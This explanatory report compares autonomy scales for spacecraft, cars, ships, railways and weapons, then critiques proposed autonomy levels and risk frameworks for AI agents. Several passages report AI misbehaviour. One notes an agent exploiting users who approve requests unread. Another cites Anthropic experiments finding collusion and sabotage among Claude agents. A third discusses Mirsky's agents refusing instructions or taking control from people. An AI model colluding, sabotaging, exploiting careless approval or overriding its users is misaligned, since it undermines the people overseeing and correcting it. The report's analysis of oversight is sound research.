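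According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the wording changed that night from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol", and then to an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates considered a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

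The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it doesn't specify what the instrument should contain or whether it will be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the US and Russia. Because the next stage also requires consensus, either country can block a binding text again. Løvold expects states that want a binding text to pursue it elsewhere, which would allow them to finish a treaty without the countries whose weapons it most concerns.

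### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, the meaning of "fully autonomous" had come up in a contract dispute. The Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He thought they might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon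 would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's definition differs from the Pentagon's. A ship's gun that fires at missiles while a sailor can stop it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. Under Anthropic's wording, it may not be *fully* autonomous, because the sailor is arguably still in the loop. An official complained to Axios that the company's two restrictions left large grey areas.

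The dispute, however, was about who could impose the limit, not about that difference. The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, so the two sides' stated positions were nearly the same. Anthropic wanted the limit in the contract, and the Pentagon would not let a supplier restrict lawful military operations. A perfect definition of "autonomous" would have removed the grey areas without settling that disagreement, and the lawsuits that followed concerned the government's treatment of a supplier rather than the meaning of the word.

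OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. The wording OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement also cites Directive 3000.09. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can revise it, so the restriction may rule out very little.

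OpenAI also relied on a technical limit. Its models would run only in the cloud, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This safeguard is stronger for a missile that has to work without a radio link than for a drone that keeps one, since a model in a data centre could select the drone's targets while the connection held.

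## Why the scales diverged: one machine classified by all of them

There are at least eight autonomy scales or sets of categories for spacecraft, cars, ships and military machines. Comparing them on the same six questions shows how little they record in common. A dash means the scale does not record the answer.

| Scale | What it grades | What rises | Where the human is | How soon the human must act | Fallback | Who answers |
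|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European space levels | A spacecraft's mission work | How early and how loosely people give instructions | On the ground | Hours, set separately for each mission | Safe mode, in separate requirements | – |
| J3016 (road) | One driving feature | The system's share of the driving, then the fallback, then the conditions | Role, not place | "Several seconds", at Level 3 | Separates Level 3 from Level 4 | – |
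| IMO degrees, 2018 | A ship | Control leaves the ship, then the crew does, then software decides | Aboard or elsewhere | – | – | – |
| IMO code, 2026 | Each function in each phase of a voyage | Nothing | Recorded for each function | "Ample time" | States tested in advance | One master |
| Lloyd's Register levels | A ship's systems | The system's share, then human inattention | – | – | – | – |
| Autonomous Control Levels | An uncrewed aircraft | Ability | Only at level 0 | – | Return to base, from level 3 | – |
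| ALFUS | A machine on a mission | Three separate scores | How often people interact, not where | – | – | – |
| Pentagon categories | A weapon | Nothing | Role, not place | Before unacceptable damage, if supervised | Break off or ask the operator | Officials approve the weapon, not each attack |

The 2026 ship code fills every column about people, and it has no levels.

### One vessel, eight verdicts

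Suppose a cargo vessel of 3,000 gross tonnage sails from Bergen to Rotterdam with nobody aboard. Its master works ashore and has approved the route. The software follows the route, avoids other vessels, and can take the ship to shallow water and anchor if it can't continue. An operator ashore watches and can override the software, but the designers don't rely on the operator to spot hazards or answer alarms.

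| Scale | Verdict | Rule that produces it | Stretched beyond its field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European space levels | E3 | The craft adapts to events within a plan that people approved | Yes, from spacecraft |
| J3016 | Level 4 | The system does all the driving and its own fallback, within limits | Yes, from road vehicles |
| IMO degrees | Four | The ship's own system makes the decisions | No |
| IMO code | Navigation autonomous, supervised from ashore, nobody aboard | The record lists who performs and who supervises each function | No |
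| Lloyd's Register levels | AL 4 | The system decides and acts under supervision | No |
| Autonomous Control Levels | 4, with some 5s | The best-fitting description under each heading | Yes, from aircraft |
| ALFUS | High independence, lower scores for mission and environment | Three axes, with no agreed weights | Hardly, since it covers uncrewed systems in general |
| Pentagon categories | None | The directive leaves out unarmed vehicles | It can't be stretched this far |

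Four of these classifications include a 4, and the number means something different in each. On the road scale, a 4 means the software can manage without a person, while on the Lloyd's Register scale it means a person supervises the software.

SAE International's road scale, J3016, needs the most care to apply, because it covers only motor vehicles on roadways and because knowing that an operator watches is not enough to settle the level. The vessel would be at Level 3 if its designers relied on the operator to answer alarms, and at Level 2 if they relied on the operator to notice what the software missed, even if the screens and the operator were identical.

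The vessel gets a mixed rating on the aircraft scale because Clough describes each level under four headings. *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, a review of automation levels for the construction industry by the British transport research company TRL, reproduces the full table. The vessel detects others with its own sensors, which matches level 5 under "observe", and avoids collisions, which matches level 5 under "decide". Under "act" it reaches only level 4, because it carries out its own plan rather than a group's.

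### Changing one thing at a time

Each column below starts again from the original vessel. A dash means that the verdict stays the same.

| Scale | The link fails | The operator starts steering | Two engineers come aboard | A gun is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European space levels | – | E1 | – | – |
| J3016 | – | Level 0 | – | – |
| IMO degrees | – | Three | – | – |
| IMO code | Degraded or fallback state | Navigation becomes remote | The master should be aboard | – |
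| Lloyd's Register levels | AL 6, read literally | AL 0 to 2 | – | – |
| Autonomous Control Levels | – | 0 | – | – |
| ALFUS | Environment and independence may rise | Independence falls | – | Mission may rise |
| Pentagon categories | – | – | – | Depends on who selects targets |

When the link fails, the machine's level on the space scale stays the same, even though lost contact is supposed to be the main problem for spacecraft. On the Lloyd's Register scale, a broken radio makes the ship look more autonomous, because nobody is supervising it any more. The same happens on the 1978 list, where level 6 becomes level 7 because an operator who can't receive a warning can't veto anything.

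The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* covers this case in the most detail. Under the code, someone should monitor the link against stated requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. If its approved limits allow it to navigate unwatched in open water, the ship may continue in a degraded state. The engines and electrical systems should also tolerate losing the link.

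**The operator starts steering.** The vessel's classification changes on every scale except the Pentagon's. It drops one IMO degree but four road levels. The online taxonomy in FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) gives the road rule: "Remote driving is not driving automation". In the ship code, only the navigation entry changes, and the engines can remain autonomous. The code also forbids control from two places at once, so the operator has to take over fully or not at all.

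**Two engineers come aboard** to repair a pump, and neither can navigate. The IMO degree stays the same, because degree four doesn't specify whether anyone is aboard. Crew affect the degree only when someone ashore is steering, and then only if they are available to take control. The space levels, the Autonomous Control Levels and ALFUS were designed for machines with nobody aboard, so strictly they would stop applying, though nothing in their level definitions would change the machine's rating.

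The 2026 code calls for several precautions when people are aboard, regardless of how the ship steers. The master should be aboard whenever anyone else is, so a pump repair may require a third person on the ship. Fire-extinguishing systems should give a warning on board before they discharge, and nobody should be able to start machinery remotely while an engineer is working on it.

Fitting a gun clearly changes the machine's classification only under the Pentagon's categories. The gun is semi-autonomous if the operator ashore selects each target, and operator-supervised if software selects the targets and the operator can stop the attack in time. If the link then fails, nobody can stop the attack, and the gun no longer meets the definition of operator-supervised. These categories apply only if the weapon belongs to the US military.

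The ship code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. It still covers an armed merchant ship, because the exclusion depends on the ship's legal status rather than its armament. Adding a gun does not by itself change the ship's score on Clough's scale. Software that chose targets would raise the score under "decide" to 8, but going by the wording, a vessel that only photographed the targets it chose would score the same.

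### Four explanations

The scales might differ because of physical constraints, the law already in force, the institutions that wrote them, or their intended purpose. The best evidence available comes from comparing pairs of scales that share some of these factors but not others.

| Pair | Physical constraints | Law | Institution | Purpose | Resulting scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO degrees and Lloyd's Register levels | same | same | different | different | different |
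| IMO degrees and IMO code | same | mostly the same | same | different | different |
| European air traffic scales, 2012 and 2020 | same | mostly the same | same | different | different |
| J3016 and the Rhine levels | different | different | different | similar | nearly the same |

SESAR, Europe's research programme for air traffic management, produced both air traffic scales for the same airspace but for different readers. TRL reports that the 2012 scale, meant for designers, has six levels for gathering information, six for analysing it, seven for deciding and nine for acting, and deliberately has no overall level. For the 2020 master plan, which non-experts would read, SESAR condensed this scale into six levels and combined it with the car levels.

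Purpose is the only column that matches the result in all four rows. But four pairs is a small sample, and each has another possible explanation. For example, IMO had eight years to learn from its first attempt, and the Rhine commission may simply have copied a well-known scale.

Physical constraints better explain why people in a field want automation than how they define its levels. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) gives the familiar reasons for automating spacecraft: they are remote, nobody can repair their hardware, and communication is delayed and intermittent. But the closely related *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) proposes levels 0 to 5 that parallel those for cars and aircraft, for consistency. An older scale is better evidence that physical constraints shape the levels. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) quotes six space levels from a 2006 survey,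 and the upper ones depend on whether the reasoning happens on the ground or on board. One of the six, "intelligent reasoning on ground with human control", describes the AI-planned Mars drives of December 2025 quite well.

The law in force clearly shaped the maritime documents. IMO chose its degrees to test treaties that assume a crew, and the rules about the master and about warships follow legal categories. But Lloyd's Register worked under the same treaties and ignored crew numbers. The road standard is even weaker evidence that existing law shaped the scales. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *J3016* does not "impose requirements" on driving systems, and the 2018 edition lists four purposes: clarifying the driver's role, settling the scope of future laws and standards, providing a framework for specifications, and making communication easier. The committee had in mind laws that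 others had yet to write at least as much as existing ones.

Differences between institutions don't explain much of why the scales diverged, because institutions are not consistent enough in how they classify autonomy. Bodies do tend to classify what they control. IMO has authority over crewing, and the Pentagon approves weapons. But between 2002 and 2012 the US defence establishment produced an eleven-level scale for aircraft, a recommendation to stop defining levels, and a set of weapon categories without levels. The Air Force Research Laboratory, where Clough wrote his levels, also employed an adviser who worked on the 2025 spacecraft levels, which were modelled on those for cars.

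Purpose therefore looks like the strongest of the four explanations, but it is also the easiest to fit to a scale after the fact. J3016 states four purposes, and a critic could pick whichever one fits. Purpose also can't explain why a treaty review should focus on crew in particular, which depends on what is in the treaties. The most defensible reading is that purpose largely determines the form of a scale, such as a short ladder for the public or a table for an approval authority, while law and physical conditions determine much of its content.

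### The railway grades

Railways offer a test outside the four fields. International standards define Grades of Automation (GOA) from 0 to 4, and people usually explain them by who is on the train:

| Grade | Staff on the train | Their part in running it |
|---|---|---|
| GOA0 | Driver | Drives by sight |
| GOA1 | Driver | Drives, with automatic protection |
| GOA2 | Driver | Starts the automatic driving, watches the track, handles emergencies |
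| GOA3 | Attendant | May work the doors, takes over in emergencies |
| GOA4 | Nobody competent to operate the train | None |

The phrase "competent to operate" comes from Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership. Under that wording, the cargo vessel stays at GOA4 when the two engineers come aboard. It is unclear which grade applies once the operator ashore starts steering, because the grades assume that the driver is in a cab.

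Formally, though, a grade is the result of sharing basic functions between staff and system, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Grade of Automation* (2023) defines it. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, lists all 12 functions, from keeping trains apart to detecting fires. Each higher grade gives more of them to the system, but even at GOA4, staff in a control centre may handle emergencies. In the regulator's table, staff still control acceleration and braking at GOA2, whereas Europe's Rail describes a GOA2 train as driving itself.

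Classifying trains by the staff aboard can give a different result from classifying them by which functions are automated. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at GOA3 with attendants who close the doors, but the regulator notes that it could technically run at GOA4. The Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, reports that some lines meet the full GOA4 specification and still put staff on every train to help passengers. The researchers had to invent the label "Attended GoA4" for these lines, because the standard is written as if any staff aboard are there to operate the train.

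The standard's purpose helps explain its list of functions. One stated aim of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Railway applications* (2025) is to give a transport authority a baseline for requesting proposals from suppliers. The chosen grade determines which functions are mandatory, so a city that orders a GOA4 line knows what every bidder must supply. A buyer would also want to know how many staff the line needs. The grades predate this edition, so that aim is only indirect evidence of why engineers first devised them.

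The grades do not mention operating limits. TRL considers this omission reasonable for a metro, which can't leave its own track. It becomes a problem on main lines, which have level crossings, bad weather and people on the track. Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center, writing in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* (2022), doubts that main-line tasks will pass from staff to machines one grade at a time. He expects the last 20 to 30% of the work to remain with people, and proposes trains that detect when they reach their limits and call a remote operator. His early results suggest that such operators would be less tired than GOA2 drivers, who must watch a train drive itself.

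Engineers have started to fill the gap by borrowing from J3016, the scale for cars. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes a Chinese proposal that subdivides GOA3 and GOA4 using J3016's driving task and operating limits. Railways needed the addition because of physical conditions, and engineers probably took it from J3016 because that scale is so well known.

### Earlier comparisons and the common summary

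Earlier comparisons across industries mostly try to align the scales. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons took the SAE levels as their reference and matched the railway grades and aircraft levels to them. They found that automation had advanced much further in trains and aircraft than in cars, which is fair if one takes into account that a metro doesn't share its track with other traffic.

RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* puts cars, aircraft, ships and spacecraft in one table, with IMO's degree three beside SAE Level 3. The two are not equivalent, because the vessel steered by an operator on shore is at degree three and Level 0. The page also credits ALFUS to NASA and treats it as the space scale, but NIST coordinated the work, and it covers uncrewed systems in general.

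The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) concludes that levels from other forms of transport do not transfer directly to vessels because the sea is a unique environment. A transfer is possible, since the Rhine commission adapted the car levels to vessels in 2018, but the resulting scale omits crew, which may matter to some users.

TRL asked what the construction industry should copy from existing scales. It recommended separate levels for observing, understanding, deciding and acting, plus a statement of the operating limits and who is responsible for the fallback. One reason for separate levels was that manufacturers are likely to automate an excavator's functions one by one. People from the industry rated the result 4 out of 5 for clarity and 3.9 for usefulness. TRL's review has no section on shipping and found no public standard for space, although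 the European space levels dated from 2008.

RoboticLab explains the differences between the scales by each field's working conditions: communication delay in space, closeness to people on the road, and endurance and remote operation at sea. The common summary has the same form but names partly different constraints, with delay in space, liability on the road, crewing at sea and lethality in the military. Each part of it is at best half right:

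- Gaps in contact matter as much as delay in space, and the European levels themselves contain no times.
- J3016 imposes no requirements and assigns no liability, although lawmakers have used its distinctions.
- IMO's first degrees did depend partly on crew, but its 2026 code also covers lost connections, fallback states and the approval of software.
- The military vehicle scales ignore lethality, and only the Pentagon's separate weapon categories depend on the use of force.

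The summary works better as a list of what worried people in each field than as an account of what they wrote down.

### Away from the single ladder, with one partial exception

Several fields have moved from a single scale of levels towards separate functions and thresholds. The European space standard replaced its failure levels with detailed requirements, IMO replaced its four degrees with a table of functions, and the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels. Kugele and colleagues give a logical reason for the change, arguing that a whole machine can be classified with certainty only if all its functions are autonomous or none are. The cargo vessel, whose software steers but whose master approves the route, falls between those two cases.

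Some efforts have moved the other way. SESAR went from four scales to one when it wanted to reach the public, and the 2025 spacecraft proposals reintroduced numbered levels to a field whose standard had been relying more on requirements. A single number is evidently still useful to people who need to explain a technology quickly.

Cars are the main exception. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reviews alternatives from Philip Koopman and the driving-technology company Mobileye, and finds none as widely accepted as the SAE levels. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* reports that the standard doesn't match what its users understand and need, but that a clearly better one is hard to propose. A standards reseller lists SAE International's *SAE J3016* (2026), a September edition that keeps Levels 0 to 5 and describes them more plainly. Level 1, for instance, is now "driver support" for steering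 or speed. The British standards body still lists the 2021 joint text as current, so the new edition's status is unclear.

Cars are an exception more in the industry's vocabulary than in law. The industry still uses the scale's terms, but the people who write binding rules for cars mostly rely on one of its thresholds, which is whether someone has to be ready to take over.

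## The scales proposed for AI agents, and what they borrowed

Several scales for AI agents copy the six numbered levels of J3016, SAE's scale for road vehicles, and most of the others also rank autonomy on a single scale. But SAE wrote J3016 for a machine with one job, driving, whereas an AI agent may write a report and later change a company's database.

The scales proposed for AI agents borrowed different combinations of four assumptions: the task has clear limits, one person uses the machine, there is only one machine, and a person can take over when it gets into trouble. All four suit a private car reasonably well.

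### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run without supervision, while a far more capable one may stop for advice at every step.

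Their five levels are roles for the user. To show how the roles differ, they follow one request through all five, from a user who wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | How the user can intervene |
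|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports on demand and completes code | Controls everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
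| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and questions; it asks for passwords and for approval of the report's format | Approves or refuses when the agent asks |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and charts | Can read the log or switch the agent off |

The difference between L3 and L4 can be small. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent might pick a format and ask the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that people will approve such requests without reading them, and that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit this habit.

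The levels start from a user's request, so they assume a task with a beginning and an end. They do not assume that a person can always take over, since users can count on being able to do so only at L1 and L2.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Their proposal adds a check that J3016 lacks, since an outside body would test the agent before issuing a certificate and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool.

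### Capability and autonomy

An earlier scale tied autonomy more closely to capability. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) ranked progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They named J3016 as a model for using levels, and added six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They matched each one to the level of AI capability that would make it possible or likely. Their examples included summarising documents on request at level 2 and autonomous personal assistants at level 5. They expected level 5 to need AI better than 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks.

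*Levels of AGI* (2023) says that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without determining it, so designers could always choose a lower one. But people have also handed over tasks well before AI reached the matching capability, and some of these, such as sending meeting reminders, don't require exceptional ability. By early 2026 some agents were sending such reminders and sorting customer service requests with little instruction, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the 2023 levels as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities.

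*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds instead. Its level 0, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while level 1 requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. A level 0 script can score higher for autonomy than a level 1 agent because the score depends on how hard the task is.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate autonomy separately from three other properties. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity covers subgoals and trade-offs, and generality is the range of tasks. They rated four systems:

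| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo's actions affect only a board game. The other three columns show why the two need different precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a model's profile can change when developers add tools or memory.

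Their autonomy ratings, A.0 to A.5, are adapted from J3016's levels but omit the fallback. A car at Level 4 has to reach a safe state by itself. At A.4, an agent works independently in certain circumstances, and its principal, usually the person or group directing it, oversees it when those circumstances no longer hold. That is closer to J3016's Level 3. An agent could qualify for A.4 even if it had no way to stop safely while its principal was asleep.

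The efficacy rating also has a gap. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones where it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's customer records fits none of the three, because it does real damage without a human intermediary or a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some ability to act more directly through other software. Direct action on software deserves its own category because it is most of what many agents now do.

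### Six meanings of level 3

The scales that copy the road levels most literally are for data agents, which use a language model to manage, clean and analyse data. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from using the same name for a chatbot that suggests database queries and a system that runs an entire analysis. They credit J3016 with helping people assess liability and clarify accountability, although SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal.

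At L1, their data agent answers questions. At L2, it uses tools within a process that a person designed, and at L3, it designs the process itself while a person supervises. An L4 agent looks for problems worth solving without instructions or supervision, and an L5 agent invents new methods. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for a database conference, uses the same levels and describes the most advanced systems as "Proto-L3".

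These levels share J3016's numbers but measure something else. Level 5 on the road differs from Level 4 in where the car can drive, while L5 for data agents differs from L4 in how inventive the software is, which has little to do with supervision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. A data agent that devised a new method while a person checked every step would be as inventive as an L5 agent but supervised as closely as one at L3 or below.

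Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the car levels and keeps the handover. At L3, a surgical robot can stitch a wound by itself but calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. Mirsky then considers the agent taking control from the person, using the example of guide dogs, which learn to refuse an order to cross in front of a car. An L3 agent might likewise take over for a limited time. The other scales have no place to record whether an agent may refuse an instruction, which matters a good deal if a person is supposed to be able to take over.

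| Scale | What the machine does at level 3 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | All the driving, within limits | Takes over on request |
| Morris and colleagues | Works as an equal partner | Shares the goals and tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Most tasks | Makes the critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues | Plans and does the work | Gives advice |
| Zhu and colleagues | Designs and runs the whole process | Supervises |
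| Mirsky | Everything, in some conditions | Takes over when the agent asks |

Only Mirsky's version keeps the takeover request that defines Level 3 for road vehicles. A buyer who knows the car levels might conclude that nobody has to watch an L3 data agent, when Zhu and colleagues mean that somebody must.

### An autonomy level in a risk score

Official frameworks have mostly dealt with risk and management rather than autonomy. The EU's AI Act has four risk tiers. The US standards institute NIST organises its voluntary framework around four activities (map, measure, manage and govern). ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, argue that none of these suits agents. They add that the Federal Reserve's guidance on banks' models explicitly excludes agents.

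ARC is their attempt to fill the gap for companies that build their own agents. An assessor chooses one of Feng's five levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, the number of systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. The scores lead to one of three tiers:

- **High risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.
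- **Medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. L3 and L4 can also tip a borderline case into this tier.
- **Low risk:** every dimension scores 1.

The average never affects the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and a single 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier. Feng's L1 to L5 levels also have almost no effect. One of the twelve dimensions is called autonomy, and an agent with no real-time oversight scores 3 on it, so an L5 agent would normally be in the top tier anyway. Liu and colleagues work through seven typical agents, and removing Feng's levels would not change the tier of any of them.

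The tier mostly reflects the agent's most dangerous feature, which is a defensible way to sort risks. In the example given, a decision-support system at L1 or L2 only advises people but is high-risk because it may read regulated data.

Liu and colleagues' example of a purchasing and payment agent is less convincing. They give it a 1 for authority to act, the score for agents that can only read or advise, and rate it medium risk. Under their rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would make it high-risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but in this case the score determines whether the agent needs controls such as outside validation.

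### One person and a thousand agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the work by November. The agents had general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Anthropic says its newest models took 30 hours to produce their version of the proof.

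Nobody can take over from a team like that the way a driver takes over from a car. If one person spent a minute on each of 1,000 agents, checking them all once would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, more than half of a 30-hour run. The person could stop the team or change its instructions but could not do its work. A proof checker helped in this case because it could verify the result without anyone reading every line. It would not have detected an agent opening files unrelated to the proof, and no such checker exists for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

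Teams of agents also create a problem because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. Suppose a lead agent hands part of a proof to a helper, edits the helper's plan and can take over its work at any time. The helper is at L2, but the lead agent is at L5 if it never consults the researcher. A certificate marked "L2" would suggest that someone was watching the helper closely, even though no human had seen its work. Feng and colleagues proposed certificates partly to help developers choose agents that work well together. For oversight, the certificate would also need to specify whether the user is a person.

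ARC gives a team the highest tier of any agent in it. An agent that directs a fleet of others scores 3 for control, which makes its whole team high-risk, while a team of equals could stay in a lower tier however large it grew. This ranking looks backwards given the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. The agents cooperated efficiently when they could use one another as tools, but had trouble dealing with long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Liu and colleagues plan to extend ARC to multi-agent systems.

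The assumption of a single user is weakening too. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* calls the older arrangement "single-player" and describes groups of people who now share a workspace with agents. If one colleague tells an agent to ask before deleting files and another tells it to go ahead, the agent is at a different level for each of them. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the initial request, which gives the second colleague no role.

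Some agents now start work without a request. At the top of the orchestration axis in Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a program turns a backlog or schedule into continuous work, and people step in only when something fails. Osmani ranks this above arrangements in which one agent works alone or several work in isolation. None of Feng's five roles quite fits a person who set up the queue a month ago and hasn't checked it since.

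Handovers can go wrong even with one agent and one user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study from the same year in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how much the agent would do in response.

### What people let agents do

Researchers can measure how people use agents instead of labelling them. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed both sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents that run on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

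The median Claude Code turn, measured from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models. If the cause were purely technical, the releases should have produced jumps, so the smooth rise supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on more than capability.

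Experienced users supervised differently from beginners:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

On the 1978 list, this resembles a move from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for the 9% of turns that people interrupted, but the other 91% look the same whether or not the user was watching.

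Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). An agent that a developer intends to run at L4 may therefore behave like an L3 agent when the work gets difficult.

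Overall, 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved. The share was lower for harder tasks, falling from 87% on the simplest to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but in a sample of this size that is still about 8,000 actions.

These figures have serious limits. Claude classified the calls, and it could not tell whether a customer reviewed the work later or was only running a simulation. All the data came from one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The Claude Code figures cover interactive sessions, which presumably leaves out agents that run unattended. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 also covers only interactive sessions.

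Turn length is an especially poor measure of autonomy for teams of agents. If one agent needs 40 minutes for a job and four agents can split it evenly, the turn shrinks to 10 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that parallel work and faster models both shorten turns. Measured by turn length, autonomy could therefore appear to fall just as people began to delegate more.

### Task length and other tests of capability

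METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task would take a person. This is easy to confuse with turn length. Anthropic's February study cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since surpassed.

A model with a five-hour result may have run for much less than five hours. The result also doesn't measure how closely people supervise the model in practice, because METR's tests involve no human help and no real consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using task length to measure goal complexity, which seems more suitable than using it to measure autonomy.

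Anthropic warns that METR's hours and its own turn lengths are not directly comparable, yet concludes from them that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, and a 50% success rate is a good reason to keep watching the models. Anthropic's internal figures are somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But improvements in the models could explain both changes.

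Feng and colleagues say that evaluations of agents mostly test capability. Lassiter and Bent, whose compendium treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent, similarly object that the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measure specific skills, such as competitive programming, rather than the components of those dimensions. An agent would get the same programming score whether its developer sold it with approval required for every step or for none.

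Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. The least help that works determines the agent's autonomy level. Companies' safety tests may miss an agent that can't earn money by itself but can after one click of approval. Such an agent is nearly as risky as one that needs no click, and assisted evaluation would catch it.

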